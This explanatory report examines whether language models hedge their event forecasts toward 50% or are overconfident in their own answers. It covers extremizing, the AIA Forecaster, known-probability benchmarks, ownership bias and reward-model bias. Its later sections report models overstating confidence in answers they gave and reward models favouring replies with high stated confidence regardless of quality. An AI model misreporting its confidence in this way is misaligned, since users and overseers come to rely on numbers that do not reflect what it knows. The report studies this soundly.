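A forecast of 60% looks the same whether the evidence supports 60% or 90%. Researchers can look for hedging by checking many forecasts against outcomes, comparing them with those of a better-informed forecaster, or asking the model questions whose true probabilities they know. They can also check whether the model's final number matches the conclusion of its reasoning. With each method, they can mistake something else for hedging.

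### The recalibration slope

A single number, a slope fitted to log odds, can summarize how far a set of forecasts leans toward 50%. The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). They are 0 at 50%, about 0.41 at 60% and about 2.20 at 90%, with the same figures below zero for 40% and 10%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of prediction markets, takes many prices and outcomes and fits

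log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the forecast

choosing a and b to make the actual outcomes as likely as possible. When a is close to zero, a slope b above 1 means that the forecasts are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. The regression works equally well for language models. The hedger in the earlier worked example, who says 60% when the chance is 90%, has a slope of 2.20/0.41, or about 5.4. A forecaster who always says 50% has no slope at all, because its log odds never vary.

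The intercept a measures a general lean toward yes or no. It is negative if events happen less often than forecast at every level, as with the sagging curves that FutureSearch found. Together, a and the slope b also give the probability that the forecasts are pulled toward. This is the probability that the fitted line leaves unchanged, and its log odds are −a/(b − 1). With a = 0.85 and b = 2, it is 30%. A model that falls back on a 30% base rate whenever it is unsure would produce this result, and someone who looked only at the slope would mistake it for hedging toward 50%.

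A slope reliably above 1 shows that the forecasts as a group should have been more extreme, but it doesn't explain why the model was too cautious.

A slope of 1 doesn't rule out hedging, either. As in any calibration test, hedged forecasts can cancel out overconfident ones. Random error also lowers the slope, because many of a noisy forecaster's most extreme forecasts are extreme by accident. A model that shades its forecasts toward 50% and also adds random error can therefore have a slope of exactly 1.

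The result also depends on how researchers ask. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), most models were overconfident, and one, Qwen-32B, gave near-certain probabilities to events that happened half the time. But when the models forecast through a narrative instead of directly, two Claude Sonnet models gave 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) also finds that written forecasts are overconfident, and that a model's token probabilities often move toward 0 or 1 when it writes out a rationale before answering yes or no.

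### Extremizing

If forecasts are too close to 50% by a steady factor, one can correct them by multiplying their log odds by a number d above 1. This is called extremizing. In terms of probabilities, a forecast p becomes

pᵈ / (pᵈ + (1 − p)ᵈ)

With d = √3, or about 1.73, a forecast of 60% becomes 67%, because its odds are 1.5 to 1 and 1.5 to the power 1.73 is about 2. A forecast of 85% becomes 95%, and one of 40% becomes 33%. A forecast of exactly 50% does not change, so extremizing could not help the two Claude Sonnet models. Extremizing also makes every forecast on the wrong side of 50% worse.

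Platt scaling, an older machine learning method, multiplies the log odds by a factor and can add a constant, as the recalibration regression does. Alur and colleagues show that without the constant, Platt scaling is the same as extremizing. If the model is overconfident, the right factor is below 1, which pulls forecasts toward the middle.

### The AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues made this correction the last step of the AIA Forecaster, the Bridgewater system they described in November 2025. Ten agents search the news independently, and each gives a probability. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements among the ten and runs further searches to resolve them. The supervisor's revised forecast replaces the average of the ten only if the supervisor reports high confidence in it. Finally, the system multiplies the log odds of the result by √3.

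The researchers added the last step because they think language models "hedge too much and are too cautious", probably due to RLHF. They report in a footnote, without figures, that changing the prompt was largely ineffective.

They give two reasoning traces by OpenAI's o3 as examples. One is the forecast about a corporate bond index, in which o3 went from 62% to 60%. The other is a forecast, as of July 2024, of whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-meter freestyle a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, from which o3 calculated a 0.13% chance that it would be broken in any given week. It then noted that swimmers tend to break records at major meets, that the Olympic pool in Paris was about to open, and that Wikipedia, which the question relied on, might change. It wrote that it would "shave the probability from 98% to 97%" to "hedge" these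 unknowns, and Cielo did keep the record.

Although o3 used the word "hedge", 97% may have been about right, because the Olympic race over that distance took place within the month. The change also raised the Brier penalty only slightly, from 0.0004 to 0.0009.

The measured result is stronger evidence than the traces. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, the average of the ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140, and Platt scaling with √3 lowered it to 0.1076. This moved the system from slightly worse than the median superforecaster, who scored 0.1110, to slightly better, though neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. Forecasts between 60% and 80% improved most, followed by those between 20% and 40%. Shading toward 50% would produce this pattern. If the model had merely leaned toward yes, the scaling would have improved the low forecasts but not the high ones.

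The size of the correction needed is less certain. When the researchers fitted Platt scaling to the questions Halawi and colleagues used and then applied it to ForecastBench, the score fell only to 0.1104, giving a little over half the improvement from √3.

These figures show that the averaged forecasts were too close to 50% on this benchmark, but not whether each run hedged. Alur and colleagues also report the factor that would have given the best score in hindsight, which was 2.27 for their system and 1.72 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters have had no RLHF, so a factor of around 2 is not a sign of RLHF.

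The paper's numbers also don't support its illustration, in which a model gives 0.6 to an event with a true probability of 0.85. Moving from 0.6 to 0.85 requires multiplying the log odds by about 4.3. The best factor for the system, 2.27, moves 0.6 only to 0.72. The shading in the two traces is even milder, since a factor of 1.12 would undo the step from 98% to 97%, and 1.21 would undo the step from 62% to 60%.

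The factor √3 is a compromise for combining forecasts, not a measure of hedging. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) looked for a method that works tolerably well however much information the forecasters share. A much larger factor is best if the forecasters have independent information, and no correction is needed if they all know the same things. The best compromise rises from 1.29 for two forecasters to about 1.62 for ten, and approaches √3 as the number grows.

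Their theorem also concerns estimates of quantities such as economic growth. Its adjustment multiplies the average's distance from the prior, the estimate one would make without the forecasters' evidence. With a prior of 50%, a factor of √3 would turn a forecast of 85% into 111%. With a prior of 30%, it would raise a forecast of 40% to 47%, whereas multiplying the log odds by √3 lowers it to 33%. Alur and colleagues chose √3 to avoid fitting a number to their own benchmark, which is a reasonable precaution, but the theorem doesn't establish how far to move a language model's probabilities away from 50%.

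### Why averages come out too cautious

Superforecasters' averaged forecasts could need a factor of 1.72 even if none of them hedged, because an average of good forecasts is usually too close to 50%. Suppose two advisers start from even odds and each receives a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they multiply the odds by 49/9, or about 5.4, which makes the event 84% likely. But the advisers' average forecast is still 70%. Each gave the right probability for what they knew, yet their average needs a factor of 2 to reach the 84% that their combined evidence justifies.

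Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain how this happens in a crowd. Sensible forecasters keep their probabilities closer to fifty percent because they know they are missing information. Others in the group have some of that information, so the group as a whole is justified in being more confident than its typical member. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) makes the argument mathematically, showing that a weighted average can't fully combine the information spread among the forecasters.

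How much to extremize depends on how much information the forecasters share, which can't be determined from their forecasts alone. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket that holds one fair coin and one coin with two heads. Someone draws a coin and flips it, and it lands heads. An observer who sees this should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. If two observers each report 2/3, their joint answer should be 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw separate flips of it.

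The other reason Baron and colleagues give is random error near the ends of the scale. A forecast that should be 99% can't go much higher by mistake, but it can go much lower. Suppose the evidence supports 90% and three forecasters say 98%, 90% and 60%. The high and low errors are almost the same size in log odds, but the average probability is 83%. The median is 90%, and averaging the log odds also gives about 90%.

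Random error therefore affects the mean but not the median, at least in a large group, whereas missing information affects both. Baron and colleagues used this difference to separate the two causes. Using forecasts of international events from a tournament with about 2,000 participants, they split the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise and searched for the factor that gave the best Brier score over 80 questions. The table also includes the two factors from Alur and colleagues, which come from different questions.

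| Forecasters | Combined by | Best factor |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 |
| Self-rated experts | Mean | 2.43 |
| Self-rated nonexperts | Median | 2.34 |
| Self-rated nonexperts | Mean | 3.08 |
| Superforecasters | Median | 1.72 |
| AIA Forecaster | Mean of ten runs, or the supervisor's revision | 2.27 |

The AIA Forecaster's factor is well within the range for human forecasts. As the theory predicts, the mean needs a larger factor than the median, and nonexperts, who are missing more information, need a larger one than experts. Extremizing also helped people more, lowering the Brier score of the nonexperts' mean from 0.196 to 0.139, although Baron and colleagues chose the factor after seeing the outcomes. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) found that a formula with one adjustable factor beat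 several standard ways of combining forecasts from over 1,300 experts.

None of this shows whether the individual forecasters retreated toward 50% by the right amount. Baron and colleagues say they have no way to know whether this "regression is optimal, too much, or too little". They also found groups whose best factor was below 1, presumably because the individual judgments were much too extreme. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) ask when to extremize an average and when to do the opposite.

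### Ten runs of one model

The argument about averages applies less well to repeated runs of one model than to different people. The ten runs of the AIA Forecaster share one network and can search the same news, so they are more like people who have seen the same evidence than people who have each seen different evidence. Each run still chooses its own searches and may miss an important fact or rely on a wrong base rate, but much of the difference between runs is probably noise. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) found that even among human forecasters, simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise.

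Averaging forecasts lowers the expected Brier score by the mean squared distance between the individual forecasts and their average. In the published AIA results, one randomly chosen run scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140. Averaging therefore lowered the score by roughly 0.0042, which suggests that a run was typically about 6.5 percentage points from the average.

If every run is calibrated, this disagreement determines how far the averages should move. The best straight-line stretch is 1 plus the ratio of the mean squared disagreement to the variance of the averages across questions. Suppose the two advisers' evidence can point either way, so each says 70% or 30%. They disagree on 42% of questions, and when they do, each is 20 points from their average. The formula gives a stretch of 1.72, which moves an average of 70% to the correct 84%. For the AIA runs, if the averages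 vary across questions with a standard deviation of about 25 points, the stretch is only 1.07. That would improve the Brier score by about 0.0003, whereas Platt scaling improved it by 0.0064.

Noise near the ends of the scale doesn't explain the difference either. If the evidence supports 90% and the runs are split evenly between 95% and 81%, which is about the typical disagreement, the average is 88%. Multiplying the log odds of that average by 1.1 brings it back to 90%.

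Averaging therefore seems to account for little of the underconfidence that Platt scaling corrected, and the single runs were probably underconfident on these questions too. This supports the claim that the models hedged, but not that RLHF caused the hedging. The estimate relies on an assumed spread of forecasts and on small differences between scores. Fitting a slope to single runs would be a better test, and taking the median of many runs would show how much noise matters.

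The result also comes from only one system on one set of questions. The models that Nel tested on market questions were overconfident, so a factor of √3 would have made their forecasts worse.

### Market prices as a yardstick

Comparing a model directly with a better-informed forecaster avoids the problem of averages. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes the Prophet Arena benchmark, in which models see the current prediction-market price along with other sources. For events that went on to happen, the models mostly stayed close to the price, but in a large majority of cases they gave a somewhat lower probability. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, rarely gave a probability near 1, even when the market price was close to 1.

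GPT-4 may have given less extreme forecasts than the Metaculus crowd because it knew less. A less extreme forecast is better evidence of hedging when the model has seen the market price, because it then needs a reason to depart from that price. It could have a good reason, such as contrary news, but that is unlikely to explain a consistent gap across most events.

Looking only at events that happened makes caution seem more harmful than it is. Suppose the market price implies a 95% probability, which is correct, and a model gives 85%. When the event happens, the model's Brier penalty is 0.02 higher than the market's. In the one case in twenty when it doesn't happen, the model's penalty is 0.18 lower. Over all cases, the model's penalty averages 0.01 higher, half the gap seen when only events that happened are counted.

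The comparison also assumes that market prices are accurate. If they are too extreme on some kinds of questions, a model that moves them toward 50% is correcting them. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* fits its slopes to market prices to test whether those prices are too extreme or too close to 50%.

### Questions with known probabilities

For a real election or bankruptcy, researchers see only one outcome. If they construct the scenario themselves, they can calculate the correct probability for each question. The coin-toss experiments by Li and colleagues did this in a simple case, and two benchmarks from autumn 2026 extend the idea.

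*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three artificial worlds, about peer review, company defaults, and AI agents that may be leaking secrets. In each world, hidden factors fully determine the outcome, and the researchers chose the probabilities of those factors. A model reads a short memo that reveals only some of the factors. One memo describes a healthcare company in a recession with strong cash flow, limited access to refinancing and a few large customers. Many combinations of the remaining factors fit this memo, and adding up their probabilities gives the exact chance of default, 12.3%.

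They score a stated probability q against the exact probability p with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This measure is zero only when q equals p. Unlike a calibration test, it also penalizes a constant base-rate forecast. Of the 16 models tested, GPT-5.6 Terra did best on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best in the other two worlds.

KL divergence doesn't distinguish errors toward 50% from errors away from it, so ranking models by it doesn't show which ones hedge. For example, one of the peer-review memos has an exact acceptance probability of 86%, and answers of 70% and 95.5% get almost the same penalty, about 0.07. Detecting hedging requires comparing the stated and exact log odds case by case, which the benchmark's design makes possible.

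Even then, a number closer to 50% than the exact answer need not be a hedge. The exact answer is right for someone who knows the rules of the artificial world, but the models in the main comparison had to infer them from 25 example memos with their outcomes. An ideal reasoner with so few examples would still be unsure how much each factor matters and would often give a less extreme answer. Hedging should therefore be measured against the probability that the 25 examples support, which is harder to calculate.

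*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) removes this difficulty by putting all the information needed to answer into the question. The dataset, Sys1Cal-v1, has 365 items based on 92 problems. Some state the probability of an event outright, while others require the model to derive it from counts, combine several probabilities or update on new evidence. Porcedda tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities instead of text, and SemIf, an open-source alternative. Jev can take a question as a true-or-false judgment, a rating on a scale or a choice between listed options.

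| Model and question type | Average distance from the true probability, in points |
|---|---|
| Jev, true-or-false judgment | 8 |
| Jev, ten-level scale | 11 |
| Jev, choice of "True" or "False" | 24 |
| SemIf, choice of "True" or "False" | 37 |

Jev's choice answers were often much too high, especially when the true probability was 50% or more. In Porcedda's fitted curve, a true probability of 20% becomes an answer of about 30%, 50% becomes 76%, and 80% becomes 97%. The answers are closer to 50% than they should be at the low end and further from it at the high end, so the main fault is a lean toward "True". In the recalibration regression, this would appear as a negative intercept and a slope below 1.

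Porcedda's explanation is that the model has a third answer, "uncertain", which the choice format leaves out. In one example, the model's underlying probabilities are 40% for true, 23% for false and 37% for uncertain. Dropping "uncertain" and rescaling the rest raises "true" to 63%. Reversing the fitted curve reduced the average error of the choice answers from 24 points to 12. The third answer is still a guess about what happens inside the model, because Porcedda inferred it from the same answers it explains. If the guess is right, Jev does the opposite of the people who write 50% when they have no idea, because leaving out "uncertain" raises its probability of "True".

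The results don't transfer directly to chat assistants, because Jev is a different kind of product and reading a probability out of a problem is much easier than judging one from the news. But the results confirm that one model's answers to the same items can be fairly accurate or badly distorted depending on the answer format.

### When the conclusion is weaker than the reasoning

The remaining evidence comes from comparing a model's probability with its written reasoning. For example, FutureSearch's agent calculated a turnout just above the threshold and then answered 25%, and o3 moved from 98% to 97%. Such mismatches suggest hedging, and finding them doesn't require a crowd forecast or a large set of outcomes.

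A careful forecaster should often give a less extreme probability than its argument implies, because arguments can be wrong. Suppose a model calculates a 90% chance, but one in five of its calculations contains a mistake that makes it worthless, and the chance in those cases is 50%. The model should then answer 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%, even though every written step supports 90%. The written steps may also omit something that influenced the answer.

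Researchers could use outcomes to determine whether such retreats are hedges. They would need to collect all the runs in which a model arrives at one probability and then moves it toward 50%, including the runs that turned out well, and score both probabilities. If the earlier probabilities had the better Brier score, the models were discarding good evidence at the last step. If the later ones did, the models' doubts were justified.

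## Why do the same models sound too sure of their own answers?

When researchers ask a language model how sure it is of its own answer, it usually gives too high a number. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, put six sets of questions to 11 models from five developers. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in the answers they favored and were right 79% of the time. One of the 11 was OpenAI's o3, which also produced the two examples of hedging in the AIA Forecaster report. An account of hedging therefore has to explain how the same model can seem too cautious about events and too sure of its own answers.

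### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known figures on answer confidence. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and read the token probabilities of the answer letters A to D. The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. Lost knowledge is an unlikely cause, because the two versions did equally well on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI gave to both.

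ECE has no sign, so these two figures don't show whether the probabilities became too extreme or too cautious. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *are language models good at making predictions*, gwern linked the lost calibration to the GPT-4 forecasts that Schoenegger and Park had collected. Those forecasts were "humped at 60%" and looked "mealy-mouthed" to gwern. If post-training had pulled all of GPT-4's probabilities toward the middle, that would explain both the lost calibration and the hump.

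When models judge their own answers, however, the evidence suggests overconfidence rather than hedging. OpenAI mentions GPT-4's loss of calibration while describing the model as sometimes "confidently wrong". *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models are typically well calibrated before training on human preferences and overconfident after it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that the base version of the open model Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were both better calibrated than a version also trained on human preferences, which was significantly miscalibrated.

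A model's written confidence may be better calibrated than its token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five assistants trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, on three sets of factual questions. Many such assistants didn't provide token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by asking each question ten times and measuring how often the most common answer appeared. They compared this share with the confidence the model wrote down, either for a single guess or for the best of four guesses. The table gives GPT-4's calibration errors.

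| Questions | Share of ten answers | Written, one guess | Written, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

GPT-4's written confidence was better calibrated than its repeated answers on all three sets, though with one guess it was only slightly better on SciQ. Asking for four guesses helped much more on the two sets where the errors were large, probably because a model that lists rival answers has to give them some of the probability. Tian and colleagues took the idea from research showing that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. On SciQ, however, Claude 1's written confidence with one guess had an error of 0.265, worse than the 0.216 from its repeated answers.

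### Who gave the answer?

Earlier comparisons of base models with assistants changed two things at once. An assistant normally receives its text in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's turns from its own, while a base model receives plain text. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two. They tested base and post-trained versions of six open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google on MMLU, and ran the post-trained versions both with and without the chat format. These are the averages over the six models, using token probabilities:

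| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training caused most of the overconfidence, and the chat format added a little. The increase in error varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B's error rose from 0.057 to 0.109, while that of Google's small Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.062 to 0.421. Gemma was right 58% of the time, so it would have had about the same error if it had been certain of every answer.

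The researchers then tested whether a model's confidence depends on who gave the answer. They showed each model a question and one of the options, placed either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had given it, or in the user's turn, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Written confidence in the same answer was 18 points higher, on average, when it appeared in the assistant's turn. The difference was 16 points when they measured the probability of "True", and 27 points when the model chose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 had the same bias, with differences of 11, 8 and 22 points on the same three measures.

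Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias". They recommend attributing a model's answer to the user before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. A tendency to agree with users would have had the opposite effect, making models more confident in answers attributed to the user.

In this experiment, though, the researchers placed all four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, so a model that would have chosen A also had to rate B, C and D as if they were its own answers. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% in the user's, depending on the method. The experiment therefore partly measured a tendency to endorse any answer already in the conversation. But the bias also appeared on school mathematics problems with no listed options, where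 it raised written confidence by an average of 10 points.

The same test limits how far Tian and colleagues' result applies to newer models. In the chat format, written percentages had an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.29 for the probability of "True", so asking a model to write its confidence does not reliably correct overconfidence.

### Tracing overconfidence inside a model

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts of a network that inflate written confidence. The researchers studied two small post-trained models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then wrote its confidence as a number from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, the researchers made a copy of the conversation with the correct answer in place of the model's. They then compared the two versions by how strongly the network favored high numbers, such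 as 85, over low ones, such as 15.

In some cases the model was much more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one. The researchers used these cases to trace the connections responsible. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. These connections ran mostly through the middle and later layers. Eight of Qwen's ten most important components on PopQA, a set of trivia questions, were also in the top ten on both other sets of questions.

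Changing only ten components corrected much of the overconfidence. For Llama on PopQA, the researchers tried replacing the components' activity with a fixed average and, as a milder correction, subtracting half of the shift associated with overconfidence.

| Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Activity replaced by an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Half of the shift subtracted | 0.063 | 0.146 |

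The replacement lowered confidence to about the right level and almost removed the calibration error, but the milder correction had the better Brier score. Neither changed the model's answers, so the uncertainty term in Murphy's formula stayed the same. The replacement must therefore have lost more resolution, meaning that it left a smaller gap between the model's confidence in right answers and in wrong ones.

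Zhao and colleagues tested no base models, so they could not say whether post-training creates these components, but they suggest it may strengthen them. Other researchers blame overconfidence on reward models that favor confident replies. The components respond to the answer already in the conversation, largely regardless of whether it is correct, so they may have less effect when a model forecasts an event without first giving an answer.

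### Events, answers and the future

Models may be overconfident about their own answers but cautious about events. If so, a model should give a more cautious number when it hasn't yet answered. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested this with three models and science questions at several levels. The model either answered and reported its confidence, or read ten questions and estimated how many it could answer without answering them. On expert-level physics, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 43 points to 21 when it did not answer first.

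The same change could make estimates worse on easy questions. Llama-3-70B got 90% of the college biology questions right, but the error in its confidence estimates rose from 1 point to 17 when it gave them without answering first. A model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10 points on average, so most of that error was probably underconfidence. Giving an answer first seems to raise a model's confidence whether or not the question is hard.

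This difference can't explain everything, because there are exceptions in both directions. The five models that Nel tested on market questions were overconfident about events, and Claude Opus 4.6 has been underconfident about its own answers, as described below.

Another possibility is that models hedge about the future but sound sure about settled facts. Writers usually state known facts flatly and qualify their predictions, so a model could learn both habits from them. If so, it should hedge about anything still unresolved, even its own performance.

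Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found overconfidence instead. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for almost three weeks. On the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had always said 50%. The forecasts were still somewhat informative, since the model settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 75%, and five of the other 70.

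The way the model chose the conjectures exaggerates its overconfidence, because a list of problems that a forecaster rates above 50% will include many that it overrated and leave out any that it underrated to below 50%. Even so, asking about the future evidently isn't enough to make a model cautious. A cleaner test would take an event whose outcome the model doesn't know and describe it as upcoming in one prompt and as past in another.

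### A model that always says 80%

Differences in question difficulty can produce both overconfidence and underconfidence, even if models judge events and their own answers in the same way. Suppose a model gives every answer 80% confidence. It is overconfident by 20 points on hard questions, where it is right 60% of the time, and underconfident by 15 points on easy ones, where it is right 95% of the time. If half of the questions are of each kind, the model is right 77.5% of the time overall, and a calibration test on the whole set would show an error of only 2.5 points.

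Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues trace it to a 1977 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, who found that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. It arises because difficulty changes people's accuracy more than their confidence.

Researchers can accidentally create part of the effect if they classify a question as hard because the model got it wrong, since the model also gets some easy questions wrong. To avoid this, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they could calculate. They gave models a person's sex and current age, then asked for an estimate of the age at death and the probability that this estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the actual probability from American life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average,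 while the actual probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 came close to the imaginary model that always gives 80% confidence. Its average confidence was 79.8%, and its overconfidence grew by 0.996 points for each point of added difficulty. We would expect 1 point if its confidence didn't respond to difficulty at all. The hard-easy effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models, which averaged 0.17 points. Their mean confidence of 53.5% was also close to their mean score of 54.2%.

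The difficulty of the questions could also explain some hedged forecasts. A yes-or-no question is easy when the available evidence makes one side nearly certain. A model that puts about 75% on the side it favors, whatever the evidence, will hedge when that side has a 97% chance and be overconfident on toss-ups. The GPT-4 system built by Halawi and colleagues fell furthest behind the human crowd on questions where the crowd was nearly certain. Nel's models had to answer without any news, which made the questions harder, so a fixed level of confidence would tend to make them overconfident.

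The same habit makes models underconfident as they improve. An old model that gives 80% confidence but is right 60% of the time is overconfident. If its successor still gives 80% but is right 95% of the time, it is underconfident, even though nobody trained it to be cautious. A researcher who compares the two models' calibration might wrongly conclude that a change in training caused the hedging.

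Models show signs of underconfidence on easy questions. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, the models did very well on SciQ and on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and all except the small Llama-3.1-8B were underconfident there. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 new four-option questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Its Brier score of 0.103 tied for the best, well ahead of the 0.1875 that a random guesser would get by always stating 25%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident and scored 0.367.

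One of the four types consisted of questions no model could be expected to answer, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models usually gave 25%, the right figure for a blind guess among four options, but were correct more often than that. They may have picked up clues from the options without raising their stated confidence to match. Their use of 25% resembles the human habit of answering 50% to mean "no idea", and a fixed 80% confidence doesn't explain it.

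Better models are still overconfident on some kinds of questions. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models from June 2026 were overconfident, by as much as 29 points, while the stated confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of agents that answer questions, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its top confidence band and was right about 82% of the time. On the mathematical conjectures, the gap between confidence and accuracy for a version of the same model was 51 points. A single figure for a model's overconfidence therefore means little without knowing which questions were used to measure it.

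Models may also be poor judges of which questions are hard for them. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the very hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the other tasks barely tracked how often they succeeded. Lowering a model's confidence by the same amount everywhere wouldn't fix this, because it would reduce overconfidence on hard questions but worsen underconfidence on easy ones.

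Fine-tuning can also change confidence in either direction, depending on how researchers measure it. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed models through supervised fine-tuning and compared changes in confidence with changes in output quality. Measures based on token probabilities tended to drift toward overconfidence, while those based on consistency, such as how much the output varies when researchers randomly switch off parts of the network, tended to drift toward underconfidence.

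### How random error can look like both

Random error can make the same forecasts look hedged in one analysis and overconfident in another. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued this about human judgments in their 1994 paper, *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*.

Suppose half of a set of events have a true chance of 80% and the other half 20%. A model gives the correct number three times in four, but otherwise misreads the evidence and gives the other one. For the events with a true chance of 80%, its average forecast is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%, or 65%, which looks like hedging. But among the events to which the model gave 80%, three-quarters have a true chance of 80% and a quarter have a true chance of 20%, so only 65% of them happen and the model looks overconfident.

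Every number the model gives is exactly as far from 50% as the evidence supports, so it never hedges, but it is on the wrong side a quarter of the time. Researchers who select questions on which a better-informed crowd is nearly certain are sorting by something close to the true chance, and are likely to find the model too cautious. They are likely to find it overconfident if they instead select its most confident answers, because that sorts by the stated number. This choice alone may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

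Random error can't account for all of it. When researchers sort forecasts by the stated number, such error makes them look too extreme, never too cautious. But the AIA Forecaster's forecasts were too cautious even when sorted that way, and averaging seems to explain little of that caution. Random error also doesn't explain the gap between 88% confidence and 79% accuracy in the tests by Michael and colleagues, because errors that are equally likely to be too high or too low cancel out in an average.

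## Which parts of training push probabilities toward the middle, and which push them out?

Researchers have blamed RLHF for both hedging and overconfidence. Assistants are also trained to imitate example conversations, solve problems with checkable answers and follow their developer's rules about caution. Any of these could shift the probabilities they give, and training that makes an assistant more confident in its answers might not change its forecasts of events.

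### Reward models that like high numbers

In RLHF, the assistant learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly, so a reward model that favors confident replies will produce a confident assistant. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested reward models for this bias. They used RewardBench, which pairs a better reply to each prompt with a worse one, and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each reply. In two of the tests, the reward model compared two copies of the same reply, one with a random high score (7 to 10) and one with a random low score (0 to 3). In another, the worse reply got the high score and the better reply got the low one.

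The table gives the share of comparisons in which each model preferred the version with the high number.

| Reward model | Two copies of the better reply | Two copies of the worse reply | Worse reply with high number against better reply with low number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Tulu-2-DPO | 60% | 59% | 36% |
| Llama-3 reward model | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| The same, after correction | 64% | 38% | 31% |

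ArmoRM picked the better reply 92% of the time without the added lines but only 41% of the time with the numbers reversed, so a random digit outweighed the difference in quality in most pairs. Tulu-2-DPO has a weaker bias. The model was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model, and its own probabilities can serve as reward scores.

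Leng and colleagues also compared two assistants with their versions from before preference training. On a set of common-sense questions, the earlier versions spread their stated confidence over more of the scale, while the later ones mostly gave high numbers.

They then trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B themselves with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Their calibration results were mixed, although they write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. It lowered Llama's calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons with the fine-tuned model that PPO started from, and raised Mistral's in 8 of 12, mostly by very little.

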